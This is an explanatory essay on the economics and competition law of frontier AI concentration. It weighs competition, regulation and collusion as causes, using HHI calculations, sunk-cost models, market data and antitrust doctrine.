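# Collusion, regulation or competition: how to tell why frontier AI development is concentrated

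## Three explanations for why so few firms build frontier AI

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, do it. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research group Epoch AI names the five it believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, all American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Grok). Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese companies as frontier developers because their models compete globally with fewer resources.

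Competition, regulation or collusion could explain why there are only five or six leading AI developers. If a leading model costs more than most firms can raise, competition alone will leave few developers. Government rules that make entry expensive or illegal would have the same effect, as would an agreement among existing companies to keep others out. The small number of developers is therefore no reason to prefer one explanation to another. Choosing between them requires facts that they predict differently, so each must be defined precisely enough that some finding could show it false.

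### What would make each explanation false

The competitive explanation is that developers make their decisions independently and the field is small because of costs and customers' choices. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper critical of the trend towards a few giant models, lists the pressures as the computing power needed for training, growing fixed costs, scarce high-quality data and competition for talent. Economies of scale, meaning costs per unit that fall as output grows, also favour a small number of firms. This explanation fails if able and well-funded entrants keep losing for reasons unrelated to cost or quality, for instance because a chip supplier has promised their rivals not to serve them. It also fails if one powerful firm unlawfully shuts the others out by itself, although that would not be evidence of an agreement between firms.

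The regulatory explanation is that public rules keep the number of firms low. For example, newcomers may be unable to get a licence, only large companies may be able to afford compliance, or export controls may cut some firms off from chips. If the field was just as small before a rule took effect, or is just as small in countries without it, something else is the cause. The explanation doesn't require that incumbents wanted the rule. When incumbents do bend regulation away from the public interest and towards their own, economists call it regulatory capture.

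According to the coordination explanation, the companies have an agreement. In US antitrust law, an agreement is a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and it does not have to be written down. The explanation is false if each company would have acted the same way without a commitment from the others.

An agreement can explain why frontier AI development is concentrated only if it predates that concentration. In the best-known accusation, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged deal to slow AI development. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July and mostly took place on a single day, September 12. The field was already small in 2025, so this agreement did not create the concentration, even if the plaintiffs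 prove everything they allege. It could help preserve the concentration, or it could reduce it, since rivals can more easily catch up with leaders who slow down.

A fourth explanation is that officials and particular firms agree terms under which the firms receive protection, contracts or permission to coordinate in return for something the government wants. Unlike ordinary regulation, which applies to whoever meets its conditions, such an arrangement favours its participants. This explanation would be false if officials had set the rules independently of the companies and the favoured companies had received nothing that an outsider could not also get. Huamani reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the essay at the centre of the lawsuit that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them. This request would fit the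 fourth explanation only if the government granted it on terms that helped keep the field small, perhaps through an antitrust exemption, a legal protection that lets competitors coordinate in ways otherwise open to challenge.

These causes can also work in sequence, so what produced the concentration may well differ from what now maintains it. Suppose that training costs cut a field of twenty developers to five, and that legislators then require every developer to run a safety programme with a large fixed cost, which the five can afford but a sixth cannot. Competition would explain the fall to five developers, while regulation would explain why no sixth has entered. The five may have lobbied for the programme, opposed it or had nothing to do with it. The economist Luigi Zingales has argued that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to gain political power. *Artificial Intelligence*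 (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, cites this loop as a reason to care about more than prices.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, an input or a capability. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

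HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 percent of the market contributes more than half of the total. The index ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, here about 3.3.

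The answer depends heavily on how the market is defined, and it can change even when no firm gains or loses a customer. Suppose the four firms sell AI assistants, and an economist concludes that customers would just as readily use other software for the same jobs. If the four make only half of the sales in this wider market, their shares drop to 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, and the squares of those shares add up to 750. Ten smaller firms with 5 percent each would bring the index to 1,000, at the bottom of the moderate band. Suppose instead that only the two largest assistants can handle difficult programming work. In a market for that work alone, if the two keep their relative sizes, they hold about 57 and 43 percent, and the index is about 5,100.

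### Concentration of what

Real figures for AI vary just as much. The table's user shares come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, as reported by Nolan (2026). The figures for chatbot sessions come from the firm Graphite, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The figures for compute (computing capacity) come from estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The index for these three rows is calculated from the published shares, and the other rows are Akimitsu's.

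| What is counted | Date | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of AI assistants (Nolan) | May 2026 | ChatGPT, 46.4% | just over 3,000 |
| Sessions on six chatbots (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | ChatGPT, over 81% | above 6,500 |
| Model usage through OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Frontier models, by developer (Akimitsu) | 2025 | not given | about 490 |
| Frontier models, by developer's country (Akimitsu) | January–July 2026 | not given | about 5,540 |
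| Compute used by five US developers (Epoch AI) | December 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | about 2,220 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips (Akimitsu) | 2025 | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging (Akimitsu) | 2025 | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

The first two rows describe much the same products, but counting sessions instead of users more than doubles the index, presumably because people who use ChatGPT open it more often. The third row covers OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Its customers probably like to switch between models, so its low figure is a poor guide to the general public.

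How concentrated compute appears depends heavily on what counts as the market. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, and its median estimates for five developers range from 1.74 million for OpenAI down to 615,000 for SpaceXAI. These estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could lie anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. The index of 2,220, which is the sum of squared market shares, treats those five developers as the entire market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total near 16 million, of which the five used less than half. Measured against that total, their squared shares add up to only about 325, and everyone else's would add an unknown amount. Shares of ownership differ from shares of use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of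 AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

Anthropic ranks first by reported revenue, even though Claude had about a tenth of assistant users and ChatGPT nearly half. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives Anthropic a reported run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $65 billion at the end of July 2026, against more than $40 billion for OpenAI. These revenue figures are uncertain. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's at $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports. That correction moves OpenAI from above Anthropic's July figure to below it.

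For model quality, the difficulty is deciding which models count as frontier models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months. They count under a definition that allows a six-month lag, but not under a strict one. The index of 490 for developers is based on a broad sample of 164 models released in 2025 and is equivalent to about twenty equal-sized developers. Talent is even harder to measure on this scale, because a headcount gives a leading researcher the same weight as a new recruit.

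Anyone explaining concentration in AI has to specify which concentration they mean. A licensing rule for large training runs might explain why there are few developers, but it could not explain why only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Why the index cannot show the cause

The formula uses only market shares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 3,000 whether they won their customers with better products, hold the only four licences, or agreed to divide the customers by quota. Akimitsu relays a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro that even in a properly defined market, concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning share, so what matters is why it rose.

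Changes over time are somewhat more informative. According to Apptopia data published by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent and Grok's from 1.6 to 15.2 percent. The sum of the three apps' squared shares fell from about 4,990 to about 2,920, which is still far above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Swings this large are expected if the companies are competing, and are hard to reconcile with an agreement to divide up users. They are much weaker evidence about whether the companies have an understanding on something else, such as how fast to develop new models.

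### The laws, and why they treat size and agreement differently

Two American statutes and two articles of the EU treaty matter most here. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 outlaws monopolization and attempts or conspiracies to monopolize. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bars mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The Clayton Act also lets private parties sue for three times their losses under either statute, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to these laws. In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which roughly corresponds to section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly substitute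 coordination for the risks of competition without reaching an agreement. Article 102, which roughly corresponds to section 2, prohibits the abuse of a dominant position.

None of these provisions makes it illegal to be large. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) restates the American rule that monopoly power is lawful when it comes from a superior product, business skill or historical accident. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that false findings of monopolization discourage the very conduct that antitrust law exists to protect. In its 1984 *Copperweld* decision, the Court had said that single firms should be reviewed only when they threaten to monopolize, because hard competition and harmful conduct can be difficult to tell apart.

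Courts are stricter about agreements between rivals. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League*, a 2010 case about football teams that licensed their trademarks jointly, the Supreme Court explained that concerted action "deprives the marketplace of independent centers of decisionmaking". Banning such agreements also does less harm, because a firm can compete well without them. Some agreements may still be lawful. The FTC says a partnership restrains trade in a sense but may be lawful, whereas plain arrangements to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids are almost always illegal. The plaintiffs in the 2026 lawsuit rely on the distinction between independent and joint action. Huamani reports that they accept that each company may slow its own work for safety, and object only to the companies' agreeing to do so.

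In everyday speech, "collusion" covers far more than Section 1 prohibits. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines it as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. A quiet understanding between a company and a ministry would qualify, and so would joint conduct that harms the public without affecting competition. Section 1 requires an agreement between separate entities and an unreasonable restraint of trade. It does not require secrecy, so a signed public statement by rivals can violate it, and a private meeting between them is not necessarily a violation.

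Economists also use the term tacit collusion, for when rivals sustain a less competitive outcome by anticipating one another's reactions, without communicating an agreement. This may harm customers as much as a cartel does, but US courts do not treat it as an agreement. They look for plus factors, which are circumstances beyond the matching behaviour that make an agreement more likely than independent action. If four developers each slowed down because they expected the others to follow, an economist might call that collusion, but a plaintiff under section 1 would still have to prove an agreement.

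## Concentration that competition produces by itself

Competition can reduce a market to a few firms without help from regulators or collusion between rivals. The usual reason is a large cost that each firm must pay before it has any customers. In AI this is the cost of developing a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contrasts with the small cost of answering each further query. A developer that spends $5 billion on a model and has 10 million users must recover $500 from each of them. A rival that spends the same but has 100 million users needs only $50 from each, so it can charge less and still make more money.

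*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) adds that one general model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in code. A developer can therefore spread the training cost over many products as well as many users. Adapting the model to a particular job costs extra, but much less than training it.

### How many firms can cover a fixed cost

Suppose customers spend $90 billion a year on AI models whatever the price, and identical developers each choose how much to sell, taking their rivals' sales as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. Fewer sellers means higher prices: with N firms, running costs absorb all but 1/N of revenue. Total spending is S, so each firm has revenue of S/N and a gross profit (revenue minus running costs) of S/N². Firms keep entering until gross profit only just covers the yearly fixed cost, F. Setting S/N² equal to F gives

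N = √(S/F)

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take this formula from the economist John Sutton. With $90 billion of spending, it produces these results:

| Firms | Revenue of each | Share left after running costs | Gross profit of each | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30.0bn | 33% | $10.0bn | 3,333 |
| 4 | $22.5bn | 25% | $5.6bn | 2,500 |
| 5 | $18.0bn | 20% | $3.6bn | 2,000 |
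| 6 | $15.0bn | 17% | $2.5bn | 1,667 |
| 7 | $12.9bn | 14% | $1.8bn | 1,429 |

If the fixed cost is $2.5 billion a year, six developers can cover it. A seventh would cut each developer's gross profit to $1.8 billion, so it stays out. If the fixed cost then doubles to $5 billion, only three developers could survive at the old prices, but prices rise by about 11 percent as firms leave, so four remain. The HHI rises from 1,667 to 2,500, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, although nobody has colluded and no rule has changed. If customers' spending had doubled along with the fixed cost, all six would have stayed.

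Tougher price competition leaves room for fewer firms. In the extreme case, Bertrand competition, the products are identical and every customer buys the cheapest. Two firms competing this way push the price down to variable cost, so neither recovers its fixed cost and only one can last. Korinek and Vipra thought AI pricing was close to this extreme in November 2024, when many observers believed that the leading developers barely covered their variable costs. *Up the Stack* (2026) predicts that competition will keep pushing prices toward variable cost, and argues that developers will look for lasting profits in business products that customers find hard to leave.

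Several developers have still survived. One reason is that their models differ. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that no single model led in every use. Another reason is that investors have been willing to fund losses now for the chance of large profits later.

### When rivals raise the cost themselves

The example treats the fixed cost as set by technology, like the price of the smallest workable factory. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) distinguishes such costs from those that firms choose. Both are sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover the money by leaving the market. Research and advertising are endogenous sunk costs because each firm decides how much to spend on them to make its product more attractive.

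Because of this choice, growth in a market leads to better products instead of more firms. A better model costs the same to develop whether it wins a thousand customers or a million, so growth makes each improvement more profitable. When one firm spends more on quality, its rivals must match it or lose customers. The cost of staying in the market therefore rises as the market grows.

Ford and Stern illustrate this with a simulated market in which firms start spending on quality once the market reaches 1,000 units, a size that supports about three firms. In a market a hundred times larger, the square-root formula would allow about 31 firms if quality spending stayed at zero, but their equations allow fewer than three when firms compete on quality. Customers still gain in the simulation, because quality rises faster than price. That result depends on every customer wanting the most quality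 per dollar, so it is little evidence about people who would have preferred a cheap, basic product.

Some evidence from other industries supports Sutton's theory. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with the two kinds of sunk cost and confirmed most of his predictions. The lowest concentration they found was higher in markets where firms competed through advertising or research, and it fell more slowly as those markets grew.

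Frontier AI fits the theory unusually well because developers have a fair idea of what extra spending will buy. Korinek and Vipra point to scaling laws, measured regularities that predict how much a model improves with more computing power. Most of the developers' spending is also discretionary. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only about a tenth went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research.

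Spending has risen steeply since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that presumably pays for serving customers, so the total is an upper limit on the cost of keeping up in quality. The cost of a single training run has grown more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much in July 2026 as GPT-4 did in 2023, or about a doubling each year.

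### Chips, power and users

A newcomer with enough money for a training run still has to find the hardware. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year, and that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion up front. Five American technology companies increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

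Memory scarcity hurts newcomers more than established firms, which bought some of their equipment when it was cheaper. High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates how this affects the cost of running models. A newcomer that buys current Nvidia hardware in 2026 must recover about $0.174 for each petabyte of data the hardware delivers, while an established firm can keep running older, largely written-off chips at any price above about $0.054. The newcomer's cost is 3.2 times as high, however well it manages its equipment. These figures come from a scenario with assumed prices, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

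Users may add to the leaders' advantage by generating data that developers can train on. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is real but not the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit more than leaders from extra data if the value of each addition falls quickly enough. The effect may be growing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes continuous training on users' feedback as the first clear technical area where closed developers could pull away from open ones.

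A stronger feedback loop may come from the models themselves. Korinek and Vipra suggest that a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, and so keep extending its lead. One firm could then come to dominate the market without anyone acting to exclude its rivals.

### The forecasts and what happened

When Vipra and Korinek (2023) circulated *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the first version of their paper, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, when they revised it, sixteen developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' votes. The top four were so close that OpenAI's best model would beat the fourth-placed one only 58 percent of the time.

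The two economists still saw a growing tendency towards monopoly. They assumed that better models would keep requiring much more spending, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. But they allowed for the market to change in size, and said it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

So far revenue seems to have kept up with compute spending. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. It had earlier estimated that their revenue grew 3.4-fold and tenfold a year, respectively, after each reached $1 billion, though Anthropic's growth slowed to sevenfold after July 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and growth this fast seldom lasts. Still, revenue growth explains how costs could rise so quickly without driving out most of the leading developers.

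Later counts show that many developers have entered the market, though mostly below the top. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) found that the number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight. This second group can include developers of cheap, fairly weak models, so the eight are not necessarily equally capable. The OECD still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, and attributes this to high entry costs.

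Demirer and colleagues found a sharper divide on OpenRouter. The number of developers with models there nearly doubled in 2025, to 85. Of these, 75 released open-weight models and only 10 kept their models closed, the same number of closed developers as in April. These are running totals, which do not fall when a developer gives up, so they do not measure exit.

At least one company founded since ChatGPT appeared has joined the leading developers. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and had a model in the top three within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as proof that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Few people can spend as much as Musk. In 2024, the smaller developers Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai withdrew from the competition when larger companies hired their key staff or licensed their technology. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing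 was an important reason they withdrew.

Language models of any given quality have become much cheaper. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for them fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that a narrower measure, the price of matching the best models of 2023, had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. Customers' bills may not have fallen, though, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

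The prices of individual closed models rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in 0.9 percent of weekly observations for closed models, weighted by use, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight ones. Developers were releasing better models at about the price of the old ones, which looks like competition on quality, although steady prices can also be a sign that rivals have stopped undercutting one another. Competition on quality doesn't prove that the developers would also compete hard on price.

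The lead also changed hands often. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each topped the capability index for roughly a year, but from 2024 on, leaders were overtaken much sooner. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

### How far behind the open-weight developers are

Open-weight models are a test of how much high costs protect the leaders. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI measured a four-month lag between open-weight models and the leading models, which it compares to the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* page had put the average lag at about three months in October 2025.

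The gap depends on what the benchmark measures. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a similar range, with recent open models matching closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so public benchmarks may understate the gap.

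Some followers spend far less than the leaders. The top open-weight model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison came from the Chinese company Z.ai. Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, about one twenty-third of what OpenAI spent in 2024. MiniMax, also Chinese, spent $141 million over a similar period. Followers can save money by skipping experiments that the leaders have already done, or by training on the output of the leaders' models. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in how the companies divided their spending, but found the evidence inconclusive because they had only three companies to compare.

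Staying half a year behind apparently costs far less than leading, but it is also far less profitable. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet handled less than 30 percent of the text. Many customers evidently pay for something that the benchmarks miss, or for the last few months of progress. High costs therefore seem to protect the leaders' revenue more than their technology.

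### What competition predicts

If independent rivalry explains why there are so few frontier developers, they should keep trying to win one another's customers and bidding for one another's researchers. Leaders should lose their position when a rival builds something better, and the price of a given capability should fall as the cost of providing it falls. Developers should also spend heavily even when this hurts their profits, because any developer that cut back alone would fall behind.

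The record up to late 2026 mostly matches what competition would produce. Besides the falling prices and changes of leader, Korinek and Vipra describe newcomers paying a premium to hire people from the market leaders, and "exorbitant" salaries for those who can build frontier models. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was an operating loss of $5.2 billion, before items such as interest and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Companies that had secretly agreed to compete less hard would have little reason to spend like this, though they might still cooperate on something other than spending.

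The explanation would be less plausible if prices stopped falling while running costs kept falling and developers had spare computing capacity. Without spare capacity, a chip shortage can hold prices up without any agreement. The explanation would also be less plausible if developers suddenly stopped recruiting from one another while they still badly needed researchers. A stable ranking of developers would be weaker evidence against it, since a leader whose models speed up its own research might stay ahead without colluding. A joint slowdown in releases needs separate tests.

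Profits offer a more exact check. In the worked example, a fifth developer enters only if all five could cover their fixed costs. Four developers can therefore each earn a gross profit of up to 25/16 of the fixed cost, about 56 percent more than they need, before a fifth enters. Profits within that range are not suspicious. If four similar developers earned three times their fixed cost for years and nobody joined them, then under these assumptions something other than competition would have to be keeping newcomers out. The AI industry is not yet settled enough for this test, given its recent losses and rapid growth.

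### Could fierce rivals still be closed to newcomers?

Most of this evidence concerns firms that are already in the market. Five developers could undercut and overtake one another every few months even if a sixth could not enter the market. OpenRouter had ten closed developers and gained none between April and December 2025, which is consistent with this. The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj similarly argue that the market will probably end up concentrated despite rapid progress in models, because a few established firms control the specialized infrastructure that a newcomer needs.

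Established firms may also keep newcomers out on purpose. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an incumbent can do this in two ways. It can charge too little for a newcomer to recover its entry cost, or it can limit how open its technology is until entry would be unprofitable even at a monopoly price. Only the second method lets the incumbent charge the monopoly price later. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a version of the first, in which an incumbent sets prices above its own running costs but below a newcomer's full cost. The incumbent still makes money, while the newcomer loses money for the whole life of its hardware.

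Competition itself often closes off entry. In the worked example, the seventh developer stays out because it would lose money, and the other six have done nothing to stop it. Low prices aren't evidence of an intention to exclude either, since rivals competing for customers would push prices into the same range even if they ignored newcomers. The barrier may also shrink. In the same memory scenario, the newcomer's cost falls from 3.2 times the incumbent's to about twice with the chips due in 2027.

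This reply works only if cost is what keeps newcomers out. Changes of leader and falling prices are good evidence that existing developers compete with one another, but they don't explain why nobody else has joined them. The most useful evidence on that question would be whether well-funded newcomers that failed had been able to buy chips and cloud capacity on ordinary terms.

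## Dominance, mergers and partnerships in competition law

If a well-funded newcomer failed because no cloud company would rent it chips, competition lawyers might call this foreclosure, in which a firm uses its control of an input or a route to customers to keep rivals from competing. One firm can do this alone. To prove it, an authority has to establish which products compete, how much power the firm has and how it used that power. Feyler and Sendonaris (2026) argue in *Cracking Down On AI* that the traditional economic tools still apply to AI markets but need careful adaptation. Much of the difficulty is that an investigation can take years, while a leading model may lead for only a few months.

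### Which products compete

Authorities often define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. An economist starts with a narrow group of products, such as AI programming assistants, and asks whether a single firm that owned them all could profitably raise the price by 5 percent. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the economist adds the closest substitute and repeats the test. The market is the smallest group for which the increase would be profitable.

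How many customers the monopolist can afford to lose depends on its profit margin. Let t be the price rise and m the margin over running costs, both as fractions of the old price. The rise loses money once the share of sales lost exceeds

L = t / (t + m)

With a margin of 20 percent, a 5 percent price rise is profitable unless sales fall by more than a fifth, but with a margin of 70 percent, a 7 percent fall in sales is enough to make it unprofitable.

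Both sides of this comparison are hard to measure for AI. Developers seldom change the price of an existing closed model, so economists have few price rises from which to learn how customers respond. Many people use the free versions, for which economists must consider a hypothetical fall in quality, such as slower answers or tighter limits, instead of a price rise. Evidence of switching also goes out of date, because programmers who had no good alternative to one model in March may have three by September.

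The test can also mislead if the price is already too high. A monopolist raises its price until customers are close to leaving, so a further rise makes many of them switch to distant substitutes, which then look like real competitors. Lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case about DuPont's packaging film.

### How much power a firm has

Courts usually start with market share. Since its 1991 *AKZO* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has presumed that a firm with at least half of a market is dominant, except in unusual circumstances. American courts generally want a share well above half before they infer monopoly power. The European presumption would apply to ChatGPT if the court measured share by chatbot sessions, but not if it measured share by users.

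A large market share is weak evidence of market power if rivals can quickly take that share away. ChatGPT's share of app use fell steeply during 2025, which would make it hard to prove a lasting monopoly in chatbots. Power over a scarcer input, such as computing capacity, might last longer.

Plaintiffs can also allege an attempt to monopolize, but they must show a "dangerous probability" that the attempt would succeed. Subspace, a now-defunct technology firm, sued Amazon's cloud business in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Rival Over Cloud-Computing Monopolization Claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the claims in December 2025 because Subspace had not adequately alleged this probability. The judge allowed Subspace to amend its complaint. The ruling on the first version took about two years, which is longer than most leading AI models keep their lead.

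### What counts as exclusion

Since market power is lawful in itself, a plaintiff must also show that the firm excluded rivals by some means other than a better offer. Even a proven monopolist can win such a case. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. Two years later, the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media argued before him that Google had used its power in search to obtain their content for AI summaries without paying. Mehta dismissed their suits, ruling that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

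In foreclosure cases, authorities ask whether the firm could shut rivals out and whether it would profit from doing so. Suppose a cloud company earns $150 million a year from renting chips to a developer with two million subscribers. It considers refusing to supply that developer, hoping the subscribers will move to a second developer, where each would bring in $200 of profit a year. If the cloud company owns the second developer outright, refusing becomes profitable once more than 750,000 subscribers move. If it is entitled to only 30 percent of the second developer's profits, each subscriber is worth $60 to it, and it would need 2.5 million to move, which is more than the first developer has.

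During a chip shortage, a cloud company loses no revenue by refusing to rent chips to an AI developer if another customer is waiting to rent them at the same price. Even a small stake in a rival developer then makes refusal profitable. But a cloud company with no such stake would also turn customers away during a shortage, so refusal alone is poor evidence of foreclosure. Refusal is stronger evidence if the company had idle chips or served a less profitable customer instead.

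Exclusive contracts can also shut out rivals if they cover enough of the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 percent of the world's AI compute in December 2025. A contract that reserved all of that demand for one supplier would close 11 percent of the market to other suppliers, or 28 percent if the market is limited to the five leading American developers. American courts rarely object to exclusive contracts that cover less than about 30 or 40 percent of a market, so even a 28 percent share would probably not be enough by itself for a court to object.

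### The merger presumption

Merger control concerns a merger's likely effects, so an authority doesn't have to show that anyone has already misused market power. Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, which the agencies kept after the change of administration in 2025, a merger is presumed to harm competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors would soon enter. The guidelines do not bind judges, and *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* (Hancin and Veklerov, 2025) lists the guidelines' validity among the questions that parties litigated in 2024.

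If firms with 20 and 10 percent of a market merge, the index rises by

(20 + 10)² − 20² − 10² = 900 − 500 = 400

A merger raises the index by twice the product of the merging firms' shares. In the earlier example of four AI assistants, this merger would raise the index from 3,000 to 3,400, and the presumption would apply. In the wider software market, where the two firms' shares are half as large, the index would rise from 1,000 to 1,100, and the presumption would not apply.

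The presumption also misses purchases of small but promising rivals. If a developer with 40 percent of a market buys one with 1 percent, the index rises by only 80 points, even if the smaller one was about to release the best model available. The agencies can still challenge such a purchase, but they have to predict how successful the smaller developer would have become.

### What the FTC found in the AI partnerships

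The largest cloud companies have mostly invested in leading developers instead of buying them. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three such partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. FTC staff used the agency's legal power to demand internal documents, which the companies supplied up to September 2024.

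The investors received equity and a share of revenue, and some also gained exclusive rights or a say in decisions. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services, which FTC staff call circular spending. This lowers the investor's risk because much of the money comes back as revenue. It also leaves rival cloud companies with less of the developer's business to compete for.

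The staff named three areas to watch. A cloud company might limit other developers' access to chips or engineers. Exclusive terms and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to change suppliers. The investors might also learn details of their partners' models and finances that help them build competing products. The report does not say whether any of this happened or broke the law.

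The partnerships could also have made the field less concentrated. Anthropic might have struggled to pay for frontier training without Amazon and Google. If so, the deals that tied it to two much larger companies also kept it competing. An authority would need to know what funding Anthropic could otherwise have obtained, and on what terms.

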